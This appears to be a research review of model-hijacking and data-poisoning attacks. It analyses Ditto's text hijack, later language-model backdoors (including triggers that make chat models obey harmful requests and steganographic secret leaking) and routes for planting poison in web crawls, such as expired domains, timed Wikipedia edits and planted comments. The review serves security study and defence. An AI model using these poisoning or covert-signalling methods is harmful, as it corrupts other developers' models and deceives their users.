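Si and colleagues attacked a translator, a summariser, a model that continues text, and a text classifier. For each, they took an existing model (BART for translation and summaries, GPT-2 for continuing text, BERT for classification) and trained it further on the owner's data and the poison together.

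The table below gives Si and colleagues' results. BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and short phrases an output shares with a reference translation or summary, so higher is better. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The last column is the accuracy of a model trained openly on the hidden task alone. Except in the first row, the poisoning rates are based on the assumption that the researchers used each hijacking dataset in full.

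| Original task and hidden task | Poisoning rate | Utility, clean → hijacked | Attack success | Trained openly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation; sentiment of review phrases (SST-2) | 1.4% | BLEU 28.5 → 28.2 | 84.6% | 94.4% |
| Translation; sentiment of tweets (TweetEval) | 1.0% | BLEU 28.5 → 28.5 | 55.3% | 69.1% |
| Translation; topic of news (AG News) | 2.6% | BLEU 28.5 → 29.0 | 93.3% | 95.1% |
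| Translation; does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 2.3% | BLEU 28.5 → 28.8 | 82.3% | 92.0% |
| Summaries; sentiment of review phrases | 18% | ROUGE-1 40.4 → 40.5 | 89.7% | 94.4% |
| Summaries; sentiment of full reviews (IMDB) | 8% | ROUGE-1 40.4 → 40.4 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Continuing text; sentiment of review phrases | 9% | Perplexity 12.7 → 14.1 | 67.5% | 94.4% |
| News classifier; sentiment of review phrases | 35% | Accuracy 94.6% → 94.5% | 91.3% | 92.3% |

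The translator and the summariser performed their original tasks as well as before. They also performed the hidden tasks much better than guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for news topics, 33% for tweets and 50% for the others.

The attack's weakest result came from the model that continues text. This test is also the closest to how developers train large language models on crawled pages, which they use as running text without separate inputs and outputs. Si and colleagues think the attack suffers because such a model can drift from its prompt and may produce few of the attacker's words. For translation and summarisation models, a crawler would have to collect the input and the altered output as a pair. That is plausible for articles published with abstracts, the example Si and colleagues give.

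In the classifier test, Si and colleagues added undisguised film-review phrases to a news dataset under labels such as "sports", so a person reading the data could easily spot the mismatch.

### How much poison Ditto needs

To hijack the translator, Si and colleagues added 63,450 poisoned pairs to 4,548,885 clean ones, a poisoning rate of 1.4%. They report the rate as "less than 0.02%", but they seem to have put a percent sign after the fraction 0.0139 without multiplying by 100. With the corrected rates, the results for review phrases were as follows.

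| Poisoned pairs | Rate as reported | Corrected rate | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,450 | 0.0139% | 1.4% | 84.6% |
| 31,725 | 0.00697% | 0.69% | 75.8% |
| 15,863 | 0.00349% | 0.35% | 61.4% |
| 6,345 | 0.00139% | 0.14% | 52.9% |

The attack had therefore almost stopped working when one pair in 700 was poisoned. That rate is much lower than the 17% or more in the first image experiments, but the attacker had to supply more examples because the owner's dataset was far larger.

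A larger model was easier to hijack, with the success rate rising from 84.6% to 92.2% on the large version of BART. One translation model could also learn three hidden tasks at once, with success rates within two percentage points of those for each task alone. Si and colleagues say this took less than 1% of the training data, but the three hijacking datasets together would make up 4.8% of it.

Sets of ten words per label worked about as well as sets of 116, but a single word per label did no better than guessing. Ditto also lets the hidden task have more labels than the original task, because the labels come from word sets. With ten words each, 232 stopwords would be enough for 23 labels. Si and colleagues tested no more than four, and adding labels would leave less signal for each one in a short sentence.

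### Would the errors pass unnoticed?

Si and colleagues concede that changing stopwords can produce bad grammar, but argue that the errors are minor and won't alert an owner, since typing and grammar mistakes are common in crawled text. It is hard to accept that the errors are minor, because Ditto changed 55% of the tokens in the altered sentences in their main translation test.

In these tests, the hidden signal became useful only after Ditto had changed about half of the sentence. One round of editing changed 25% of the tokens and gave a success rate of 53%. Three rounds changed 49% and raised it to 74%.

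The published examples are also worse than ordinary typing mistakes. In one, the German for "the part where nothing's happening" became "den Teil, indem dort wieder nichts wird", which has lost its verb and makes little sense. A film summary became "Wang Ma (Paul Muni) buys O-Lan, his then wife, whom becomes an slave". The grammar is broken, the character's name has changed from Wang Lung to Wang Ma, and his future wife has become his "then" wife.

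Si and colleagues based their claim that the altered sentences are hard to spot on similarity scores and on plots in which altered and plain sentences overlap. They didn't ask people to look for the altered sentences. The average similarity was 0.54 for review phrases, 0.74 for tweets and 0.94 for news articles, so the claim is more believable for news. The attack also worked best on news, perhaps because longer texts give Ditto more places to put its words.

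The researchers also checked whether the hijacked translator's answers to the attacker's queries looked normal, by comparing them with Google Translate's. For review phrases, the BLEU score was 28.3, against 28.4 for a clean translator. But the poison consisted of edited Google translations, so the hijacked model had been trained to imitate the kind of text used as the reference, which may hide some of the damage. For tweets, the score fell from 36.3 to 31.0 even with that advantage.

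A related attack was tested on human readers. In *TrojanStego*, Meier, Wahle and colleagues (2025) trained language models to leak secrets through their choice of words. They split the vocabulary into two halves, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, so that each output token carried one bit. Three annotators judged single outputs, and their majority verdict was right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The annotators had been warned that some outputs might be compromised, and some noticed odd spellings and capital letters. The result suggests that people who are looking for coded word choice can notice it, though the 80% figure doesn't transfer directly to Ditto, which constrains only some tokens, while TrojanStego constrains all of them.

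The better argument that Ditto's data would go unnoticed is that few people read training data. If an owner checked 100 random pairs from the poisoned translation set, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none was altered. Otherwise the owner would probably find one or two bad sentences, which could pass for poor machine translation. Automatic checks can cover the whole set, but the one Si and colleagues tried also flagged a large share of the clean sentences.

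### Later attacks on language models

Ditto has had few direct successors. In 2024, He and colleagues counted only two hijacking methods, Ditto and the original image attack. In March 2026, Shi and colleagues still cited only Ditto for extending hijacking to text. Newer work on language models has instead developed parts of the idea separately.

Some poisoning needs no trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) made models insert a chosen word, such as a country or a year, whenever they performed a particular task, such as writing a poem from a title. They added 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 clean ones and tested 12 models. Eleven of the models inserted the word more than 70% of the time in at least one set-up, although the average over all models and set-ups was 39%. On average, the word appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

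This supports the idea, which Ditto also depends on, that a model can learn to recognise a type of request and change its output only for those requests. Sun and colleagues found no consistent link between a model's size and its vulnerability, so the advantage Si and colleagues saw in their larger model may not be general. However, inserting a fixed word is much simpler than judging sentiment, and the attacker learns nothing from it. The ten examples also made up 1% of a very small training set, so the result doesn't show that ten would be enough in a large crawl. In half of the set-ups, the planted word was in capital letters, so the examples weren't always subtle.

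*Phantom Transfer* deals with Ditto's most obvious weakness, its broken sentences. In it, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) told one model to favour a subject, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to everyday questions. They then removed every answer that mentioned the subject or showed a detectable liking for it. The remaining answers looked harmless. One, for example, was a three-item list of things people forget to buy for a party. Other models trained on these answers still named the subject as a favourite far more often than models trained on clean answers.

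Text can therefore carry a hidden influence without visible damage. But the attacker only changes the model's attitude, and nobody has shown that the same method can plant a classification task that works on new inputs. In the main tests, all of the training data was also poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, not their number. If that holds at larger scales, the method would be less likely to work for an attacker whose pages are a tiny part of a crawl.

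### Backdoors and prompt injection

Several recent papers use the word "hijacking" for backdoors. In *System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) cite Ditto, but their attacker is the company that supplies the base model. The company plants a trigger that later lets a user override the service operator's instructions. *Merge Hijacking* (2025) describes a backdoor that spreads when someone combines a malicious model with others. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) planted secret responses during a model's initial training, using less than 0.005% of the tokens, but each response appears only after a matching secret prompt. Ditto has no such trigger, and its output depends on what the new input means.

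In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something a finished model reads while it is being used, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (Deng, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent hijacking" in this sense. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classes such attacks as non-persistent because their effect is limited to a single interaction or session. Ditto, by contrast, changes the model's internal numbers, so its effect remains after the poisoned page has disappeared from the web.

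In *Cordyceps* (Shao, Fleming and Baluta, 2026), an attacker poisons a model's training data so that the model learns to follow instructions disguised as harmless text.

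## How does a stranger's web content get into a training set?

Hijacking data, however well disguised, has no effect until a model owner trains on it. An attacker who publishes the data on the web has to wait for other people's software to find the page, copy it, and extract the text or pictures. That software then throws away most of what it has collected.

### From the crawler to the training set

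Many owners start with Common Crawl, a non-profit project that copies part of the web every month and lets anyone download the copies. It lists 2.16 billion pages for October 2026. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the 2.10 billion pages in the June crawl came from 33.6 million registered domains (names such as example.org), an average of about 60 pages per domain. About 479 million of the page addresses had not appeared in earlier crawls.

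Replying to Allison (2024), in *URL seeds?*, the Common Crawl engineer Sebastian Nagel described how the project chooses pages. It samples domain by domain, and the size of each sample depends on the domain's rank for harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links separate a domain from the others. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* defines it for a domain *v* as

*H*(*v*) = Σ 1/*d*(*v*, *u*)

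Here *d*(*v*, *u*) is the number of links on the shortest path between *v* and another domain *u*, and the sum covers all other domains. A well-connected domain scores high because it is only a few links from most others. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to manipulate than PageRank, an older ranking that spammers can inflate by creating many pages that link to each other.

The crawler finds new addresses through earlier crawls, a small side crawl, and sitemaps, lists of pages that site owners publish for crawlers. Nagel (2022), in *Questions about using Common Crawl for another Hugging Face project*, wrote that chance also plays a part and that each site's limit depends on its rank. The crawler also respects robots.txt, a file where a site's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit. An attacker's new site can therefore get into the crawl, but it will probably contribute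 few pages if few other sites link to it, however many pages it has. Owners who run their own crawlers may choose pages quite differently.

The curation pipeline is the series of steps that turns crawled pages into training data. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented language model, gives the number of web documents that remained after each step:

| Step | Documents left |
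|---|---|
| Extract text from 104 Common Crawl releases | 252.6 billion |
| Apply simple rules and a language filter | 38.8 billion |
| Remove exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Remove near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Remove passages repeated across documents | 9.7 billion |
| Select by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

Extraction keeps the readable text of each page and drops the code around it. Simple rules then remove pages from blocklisted addresses, pages that are very short or very long, and pages full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A small classifier predicts each page's language, and the developers kept only the pages classified as English. Where several pages were nearly identical, they kept the most recently crawled copy.

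Another classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality. The developers had trained it to favor text that resembled explanations and chatbot answers over ordinary web pages. They dropped low-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times, so a planted page that scored well could appear in the training set several times.

About one in 80 documents reached the final selection. A given page had better odds, because the starting total included many captures of the same pages.

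*FLUX* (2026) describes Common Crawl pipelines as sharing largely the same core design, although the filters differ. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that used a different extraction tool and scored every document on qualities including grammar and factual accuracy. A grammar score might well catch the broken sentences that Ditto produces, which a simple length limit would miss.

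The builders of image datasets search crawled pages for pictures, record each picture's address, and copy its caption from the page's code, so the person who runs the page writes the caption. The builders of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned pictures, also used a model called CLIP to measure how well each picture matched its caption, and discarded poor matches. This filter makes image hijacking harder, because the attack relies on labels that don't match what a person sees in the picture.

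### Who controls the picture and the caption

Dataset builders publish web data in two main forms. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows that these forms have different weaknesses.

An index dataset is a list of web addresses and captions. Each user downloads the pictures separately from those addresses. Builders choose this form partly because the pictures take up too much space to distribute easily. LAION-5B, for example, lists five billion pictures, which would fill several hundred terabytes. Builders also want to avoid copyright and privacy problems. The pictures can change after the list is published, even though the captions stay fixed, because whoever controls an address at the time of a download controls which picture the user receives.

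A snapshot dataset is a stored copy of web content taken at a given time. Common Crawl's monthly releases are snapshots, as are the copies of Wikipedia that the Wikimedia Foundation offers for download. Whoever controls a page when it is captured controls all the content captured from it, including the captions. Later changes to the live page don't affect the stored copy.

An outsider has four main ways to get content into one or the other:

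| Route | What the attacker controls | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Publish on the attacker's own site | The whole page, including pictures and captions | As long as the attacker keeps the site |
| Take over an expired domain listed in an index | The pictures at the listed addresses, but not the captions | As long as the attacker pays for the domain |
| Edit a public page just before a snapshot | Part of the page | Until someone reverts the edit, but the snapshot keeps it |
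| Post on someone else's site | One comment or post, but not the page around it | Until a moderator deletes it |

An attacker's own site gives the most control and is the only one of the four routes that lets the attacker easily supply both a disguised picture and its label. The difficulty is getting a crawler to visit the site and getting the content past the filters. Unwanted material has made it through both steps. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports early evidence of propaganda sites' content in training data, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found one page of machine-made junk, designed to trap crawlers, in the public training set FineWeb.

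### Buying expired domains

If a domain name's owner stops paying for it, the name eventually goes back on sale. If an index dataset lists pictures on that domain, the buyer can put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues named this split-view poisoning, because the people who later download from the index see different content from the people who compiled it. The compilers' checks on the original picture, such as the CLIP filter, do not cover its replacement.

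Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten index datasets, from two data centres in both May and August 2022, to find out how many were available. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed, and as buyable if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) also offered it for sale. The table shows five of the datasets. The last two columns are minimum figures.

| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Share buyable for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
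|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 7 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 10 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 7 |

Older datasets generally had more pictures on expired domains, and the oldest, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces called PubFig, had the most (6.48%). But even a new dataset can include expired domains. COYO-700M came out while Carlini and colleagues were doing this research, and on the day of its release $1,000 would have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its pictures. Its builders had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains they collected early on had expired by the time they released it.

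The best-known result is that, at July 2023 rates, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 pictures, roughly as many as Salem and colleagues used to hijack an object classifier. But theirs made up a much larger share of the training data, because they were mixed with 50,000 clean pictures rather than 400 million.

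The $60 figure also applies only to an attacker who buys the cheapest domains regardless of their captions. An attacker who needs particular captions has fewer domains to choose from, though not necessarily too few. Carlini and colleagues picked ten object names and found 1,000 suitable captions for each, on domains that cost no more than $1,000 in total. They swapped the pictures only in their own copy of LAION-400M, and this made a model trained on that copy misidentify six of ten chosen pictures. A hijacker would need suitable captions for every label in the code and a different disguised picture at each address.

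Replacing a picture affects only people who download it afterwards, so Carlini and colleagues also measured how often people still downloaded the datasets. They bought six expired domains from each dataset and recorded the requests, which averaged about six per second. About 77% of the traffic probably came from img2dataset, the most popular tool for downloading such datasets, but ordinary crawlers and other visitors sent requests too. The researchers counted an internet address as having downloaded a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's pictures on those six domains and at least half of all its requests were for those pictures.

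More than 800 downloads met this strict test, meaning that an attacker could have poisoned them. The true number was probably higher, because the test misses anyone who spreads a download over several internet addresses or takes only part of a dataset. The largest datasets had fewer complete downloads than some smaller ones, since many people take only selections from them. Throughout the study, the purchased domains returned an error message instead of a picture, so no one received altered data.

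After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, published hashes of their original pictures, and img2dataset gained an option to check them. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. Users can leave the option off, and some have a reason to. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) points out that a hash check also rejects a picture that a site has merely re-encoded. Three index datasets that came out after the first version of Carlini and colleagues' paper had no such hashes.

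LAION-5B is no longer available in its original form because it contained links to child sexual abuse material and other unsafe content. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a filtered replacement and notes that a large portion of the listed pictures had gone offline. That isn't a measure of how much an attacker could buy today, since a picture can disappear from a site whose owner still pays for the domain. The prices and percentages from 2022 and 2023 are therefore a record of how exposed these datasets were, not a current estimate.

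### Editing Wikipedia before a snapshot

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but other editors often undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live site, so developers download snapshots of it instead. An attacker who made changes at random times would therefore rarely affect a training set.

The software that made the Wikipedia snapshots went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published its progress. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would copy a given article, usually to within about half an hour. An edit made shortly before that moment would stay in the snapshot even if an editor soon removed it from the live article. The researchers called this attack frontrunning poisoning.

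To estimate how often such edits would succeed, Carlini and colleagues studied public records of edits from January 2021 to June 2022, without making any edits themselves. In these records, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. A malicious edit fails if it arrives after the software has copied the article, or if someone reverts it before then. Allowing for both, Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of malicious edits would get into a snapshot of English Wikipedia.

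Carlini and colleagues say a single attacker would probably poison well under 6.5% of Wikipedia, because reaching that figure would require editing every article, and Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks those who abuse it. For a few chosen articles, the danger could be greater than estimated, because the estimate allows only one attempt per article.

Wikipedia was often easier to poison in other languages than in English. Of the 35 other editions examined, 22 had a higher estimated poisoning rate than the English one. The rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so an attacker can better predict when a given article will be copied. Developers of models for those languages also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

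Wikimedia has since changed how it produces snapshots. In January 2026, it stopped making a second snapshot in the middle of each month (Wikimedia, 2026), which halves an attacker's opportunities. It also began to publish a new set of files alongside the old ones. According to Wikimedia's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025), the software that produces the new files reads from a separate store of Wikipedia's content and does not use the old snapshot process. Carlini and colleagues' estimate was for the old process and may not hold for the new files.

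The old process hasn't disappeared, however. Wikimedia now discourages people from using some of its files, including those with every past version of each article, but it kept producing them for at least some months. *WPTokens* (2026), for example, uses a French-language version-history file dated 1 April 2026. Wikimedia also said it had no plans to drop the old file that contains the current text of articles.

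Developers may also keep using a snapshot for years. The Wikipedia text in Olmo 3's training data dates from March 2023, more than two years before the model's release. A malicious edit in that snapshot would still have reached the model, but one made in 2024 would not. Even an edit that reached the model would be of little use for a text hijack like Ditto, which needs pairs of inputs and outputs.

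### Posting comments on other people's sites

Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04% of the text used to train Olmo 3, while Common Crawl supplied 76%. Many pages in Common Crawl have a comment section, so a stranger can add text to them without owning the site or waiting for its domain to expire.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 release and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of these pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, each a question and answer totaling 37.5 words on average. They then ran the altered pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Olmo 3.

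The planted text was still present after extraction in 71.9% of cases. The filters removed far more. Simple rules on such things as length and repetition let 28.8% of the pages through, the English-language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality filter kept 47.1% of the rest. Together, the three filters kept 5.5% of the pages. The overall estimate is the product of the three stages:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

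The introduction to the paper gives 0.15% instead, without explaining the difference.

The comment seems to make little difference to whether a page passes. The filters passed 7.2% of the pages with their original comments and 5.5% with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise planted comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters evaluate the page as a whole, and a comment is usually a small part of it.

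Graf and colleagues compare the 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents collected for Olmo 3 and conclude that comments could affect more data than all of Wikipedia. The comparison is misleading because the 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of documents after it. For the same reason, 0.13% is not a poisoning rate. The share of poisoned documents in the final training set could be higher, since filtering also shrinks the total. The share of poisoned text would be lower than the share of poisoned documents, because each page would contain only a few dozen planted words and the web documents collected for Olmo 3 average about 840 tokens.

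The 0.13% also assumes, too generously, that the attacker could post on every page where the researchers detected comments. Of the 372,883 pages with comment systems in a separate table in the paper, only 84,429 (23%) allowed posting without an account. If that proportion held for the main sample, counting only such pages would lower the estimate to about 0.03%. But the table can't describe the main sample, because it lists twice as many pages with comments as the researchers say they scanned in total. Its caption mentions 100 files of crawled pages, while the main text mentions 200.

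In another respect, the estimate overstates the attacker's difficulty. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a training set, a number that earlier research found sufficient to plant a backdoor. But they count pages without comments as failed attempts, and an attacker could skip those. Once a comment is on a page that Common Crawl captures, its chance of reaching the training set is 71.9% of 5.5%, or about one in 25.

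All of these figures come from a simulation. Graf and colleagues posted no comments on real sites, because doing so could have harmed the people who run and use them. They set up private copies of WordPress, the most common system in their data, and confirmed that automated comments could appear there without a login. Real sites may have spam filters and moderators that a stored copy of the page does not show. A comment would also have to stay up until the crawler's next visit, and the crawler might not return to that page.

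The survival rates apply to one pipeline, and other developers may set their filters differently or remove all comments. Graf and colleagues acknowledge that the crawlers of major AI companies may differ from Common Crawl in what they visit, how often, and what they discard. Outsiders can't calculate comparable rates for companies that don't publish these details.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose, a step that the 0.13% figure does not include. Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had already passed the filters, asking a model to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. Planted claims that one company was better than another survived in 65% of the documents. A planted trigger (a meaningless string of letters) survived in 7%, and strings of random characters in about 1%. Paraphrasing would probably also destroy Ditto's signal,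 which depends on the choice of small common words.

### Why advertisements failed as a route

Advertising networks also put strangers' content on other people's pages. On many sites, an automated auction fills the advertising space each time someone opens the page, and the site's owner never approves the individual advertisements. Graf and colleagues therefore checked whether an attacker could get content into a training set by buying advertisements.

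Researchers examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. Of these slots, 93% held only an empty placeholder, and none contained a text advertisement. Common Crawl saves a page as the server first sends it and doesn't run the code that fetches the advertisements.

Some other crawlers do run that code, so Graf and colleagues opened 10,000 of the pages again in an automated browser. Most of the slots now filled, but 76% of them held a frame from another site. Browsers prevent the surrounding page from reading what is inside such a frame, so the text extracted from the page left out the advertisement. About 6% of the slots put text directly into the page, but the researchers found only topic suggestions generated by Google and stray code there.

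The result applies only to advertisements that networks place automatically. Graf and colleagues did not examine sponsored articles or other advertising that a site's owner adds directly, because the owner controls that content and an attacker would struggle to place it on many sites.

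## Could a hijack succeed through a real crawl?

A disguised sample that gets past a crawler and its filters is only one file in a training set. To hijack the model, the attacker also needs that file to carry the right label and needs enough others like it. The attacker must also have a reason to go to the trouble. None of the teams that developed hijacking tested it on crawled data. They put the poisoned samples into the training set themselves, so any judgement about a real crawl is inferred from experiments done under easier conditions.

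### Who writes the label

Salem and colleagues paired each hijacking sample with a random ordinary picture and kept the hijacking label. If the ordinary pictures come equally from ten categories, the label matches what a person sees only about one time in ten. For example, an image of a 3 disguised as a truck has the label "cat". The attack needs this mismatch, and whether the mismatch survives a crawl depends on where the owner gets the labels.

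If the labels come from captions or hashtags, an attacker who runs the page can choose both the picture and its label. The main obstacle is a caption filter like LAION's, which would probably remove most camouflaged samples because their images don't match their captions. For example, if a picture of a truck has the features of a handwritten 3 and is captioned "cat", neither the truck nor the 3 matches the caption. This is a guess, because the hijacking papers don't test such a filter. A model owner who uses hashtags without filtering them would be more exposed.

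If the owner crawls only the pictures and pays people to label them, the attack should fail completely. An annotator who sees a truck writes "truck", whatever the attacker had in mind. Let *h* be the hidden digit and *y* the label. With the attacker's labels,

P(*y* = "cat" | *h* = 3) = 1

With the annotators' labels,

P(*y* = "cat" | *h* = 3) = P(*y* = "cat" | *h* = 5) = 1/10

The second line holds because the attacker picked the ordinary pictures at random, so a picture of a cat is as likely to hide a 5 as a 3. The trace now carries no information about the label, so training doesn't teach the model to use it. Nobody has tested this, but it follows directly from the random pairing.

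The attacker could instead hide 3s only in pictures of cats and 5s only in pictures of dogs. Every label would then be correct, and an annotator would supply it without the attacker's help. But the model can learn "cat" from the cat and ignore the 3. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (Kirci and Gursoy, 2025) describes the same problem with backdoors: correctly labelled poison is harder to spot but is generally thought to work less well, because its content already fits the label.

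Correct labels can make a backdoor attack much less successful. *Narcissus* (2022), which proposes its own clean-label backdoor, also ran two standard backdoor attacks with false labels and with correct ones. At the same poisoning rate, success rates were more than 76% lower with correct labels. A hijacker would also have trouble using the model. They don't know which digit a new scan shows, so they can't choose a matching picture to hide it in, and the model would probably label a 3 hidden in a picture of a truck as "truck".

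Clean-label poisoning works for some purposes. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) describes poisoned pictures that a trusted labeller would label correctly but that make a model misclassify one chosen picture. The attack succeeded every time when the owner retrained only the last layer of an existing network to tell dogs from fish. When the owner retrained all the layers, attacks using 50 poisoned pictures succeeded up to 60% of the time. However, that attacker knew the model and its parameters and had the target picture while making the poison, whereas a hijacker needs the model to give right answers for pictures that don't exist yet.

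Zhang and colleagues suggested using hard-to-identify pictures. These might get past a reviewer who is checking existing labels, but they wouldn't help with annotators who label from scratch, since they would write down their own guesses instead of the attacker's label.

An attacker could also be the annotator. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that many companies send their pictures to outside firms for labelling and regard this as safe. It shows that falsifying a fraction of the labels can plant a backdoor without changing any pictures. But someone who only publishes pages on the web has no access to the labelling.

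The captions in an index dataset are fixed, but this is a smaller obstacle than human annotation. An attacker could select addresses by caption, as Carlini and colleagues did, and serve disguised truck images from those whose captions already mention a cat. The dataset builders' caption filter doesn't cover the replacement images unless the person downloading them runs it again. The number of suitable addresses for sale limits the attacker.

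One gap in this argument is that the image hijacks by Salem, Zhang, Shi and their colleagues all targeted classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Models trained on captioned pictures often have no such list and learn to match pictures with whole sentences instead. It is unknown whether such a model would learn to associate a Camouflager's faint traces with a word in a caption.

### Why translations and summaries fit better

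The publisher of a bilingual page writes both the text and its translation, so an attacker's pairs can reach the training set without passing through an annotator. The same is true of an article and its abstract.

The alterations are also less suspicious than a picture of a truck labelled "cat". Si and colleagues consider text generators natural targets because they have no single correct output. A reader who finds one of Ditto's translations clumsy has no reason to suspect a hidden task.

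The most plausible victim is therefore someone building a dedicated translator or summariser from crawled pairs. In the test with full-length film reviews, 25,000 altered summaries were enough for a success rate above 92%, and a single large review site could hold that many pages. The crawler would still have to collect most of them and match each summary to the right text. A model owner who checked whether both texts in each pair meant the same thing would probably discard many of the altered review phrases, but fewer of the altered news articles.

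Si and colleagues also gave their attack an advantage that a crawl might not. They took models that had already learned language in general and added the poison in a final, shorter round of training. Crawled text often goes into the first and longest round, and the owner then trains the model further on cleaner data, which can weaken the poison's effect.

### How much poison a large crawl would need

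Let *N* be the number of clean items, *n* the number of poisoned ones, and *p* the poisoning rate. Since *p* = *n* / (*n* + *N*), the attacker needs

*n* = *pN* / (1 − *p*)

The lowest poisoning rate Salem and colleagues tested was 17%, which gives *n* ≈ 0.205*N*. The middle column below applies that rate to training sets of three sizes. The last column assumes instead that 10,000 poisoned pictures, the number used in the 17% test, would be enough however many clean ones there were.

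| Clean pictures | Poison needed at a 17% rate | Poisoning rate with 10,000 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | about 1,020 | 67% |
| 50,000 | about 10,200 | 17% |
| 400 million | about 82 million | 0.0025% |

Nobody could realistically plant 82 million pictures. In LAION-400M, expired domains held 0.71% of the pictures, or about 2.9 million, and not all of those domains were for sale. Across the 13 datasets that Carlini and colleagues list, the share on expired domains ran from 0.09% to 6.48%, so an attacker who bought all of those domains would still have fallen short of 17%. An attacker who published the pictures on new sites would need well over a million domains, assuming one picture per page and the average of 60 crawled pages per domain.

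A small firm might crawl only 5,000 pictures to build a classifier for mushrooms or car parts, and an attacker could put 1,000 disguised pictures on one website. But the attacker would have to know that the firm existed and that its crawler would visit the site. One person could also look through all 6,000 pictures in a day or two, and an attacker could not rely on the disguise used in the early image attacks to fool a careful viewer.

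Accuracy on the digits was still 99% at the 17% rate, so the attack could presumably have worked at a lower rate. It matters more whether the attacker needs a certain share of the training set or a certain number of samples. The hijacking papers weren't designed to answer this, but two include useful comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues added the same 5,000 poisoned pictures to training sets of 5,000, 50,000 and 60,000 clean ones. The poisoning rate fell from 50% to 7.7%, but the success rates hardly changed. Si and colleagues attacked a summariser and a translator with the same review phrases, which made up 18% of the summariser's data and 1.4% of the translator's. The success rate was only five percentage points lower for the translator.

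The owners' tasks differed as well as the sizes of the training sets, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size. Both still suggest that the number of samples matters more than their share of the training set, and that the 82 million in the table is much too high. Zhang and colleagues argue similarly, though they didn't test it, that their poison would be negligible next to ImageNet's more than 1.2 million pictures. Five thousand pictures would be about 0.4% of ImageNet.

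No experiment has kept the poison fixed while increasing the clean data from thousands of items to many millions. As far as we know, hijacking a classifier trained on 400 million pictures could take anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of poisoned pictures. The attacker might need to buy only a few cheap domains, or the attack might be impossible.

### Attacks that succeed with very little poison

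Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran that experiment for backdoors in language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each one began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

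The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models see more clean data, which might dilute the poison, but also learn from fewer examples.

The researchers also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data for two other backdoors. In one, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In the other, a trigger made chat models obey harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the researchers had mixed in the poison.

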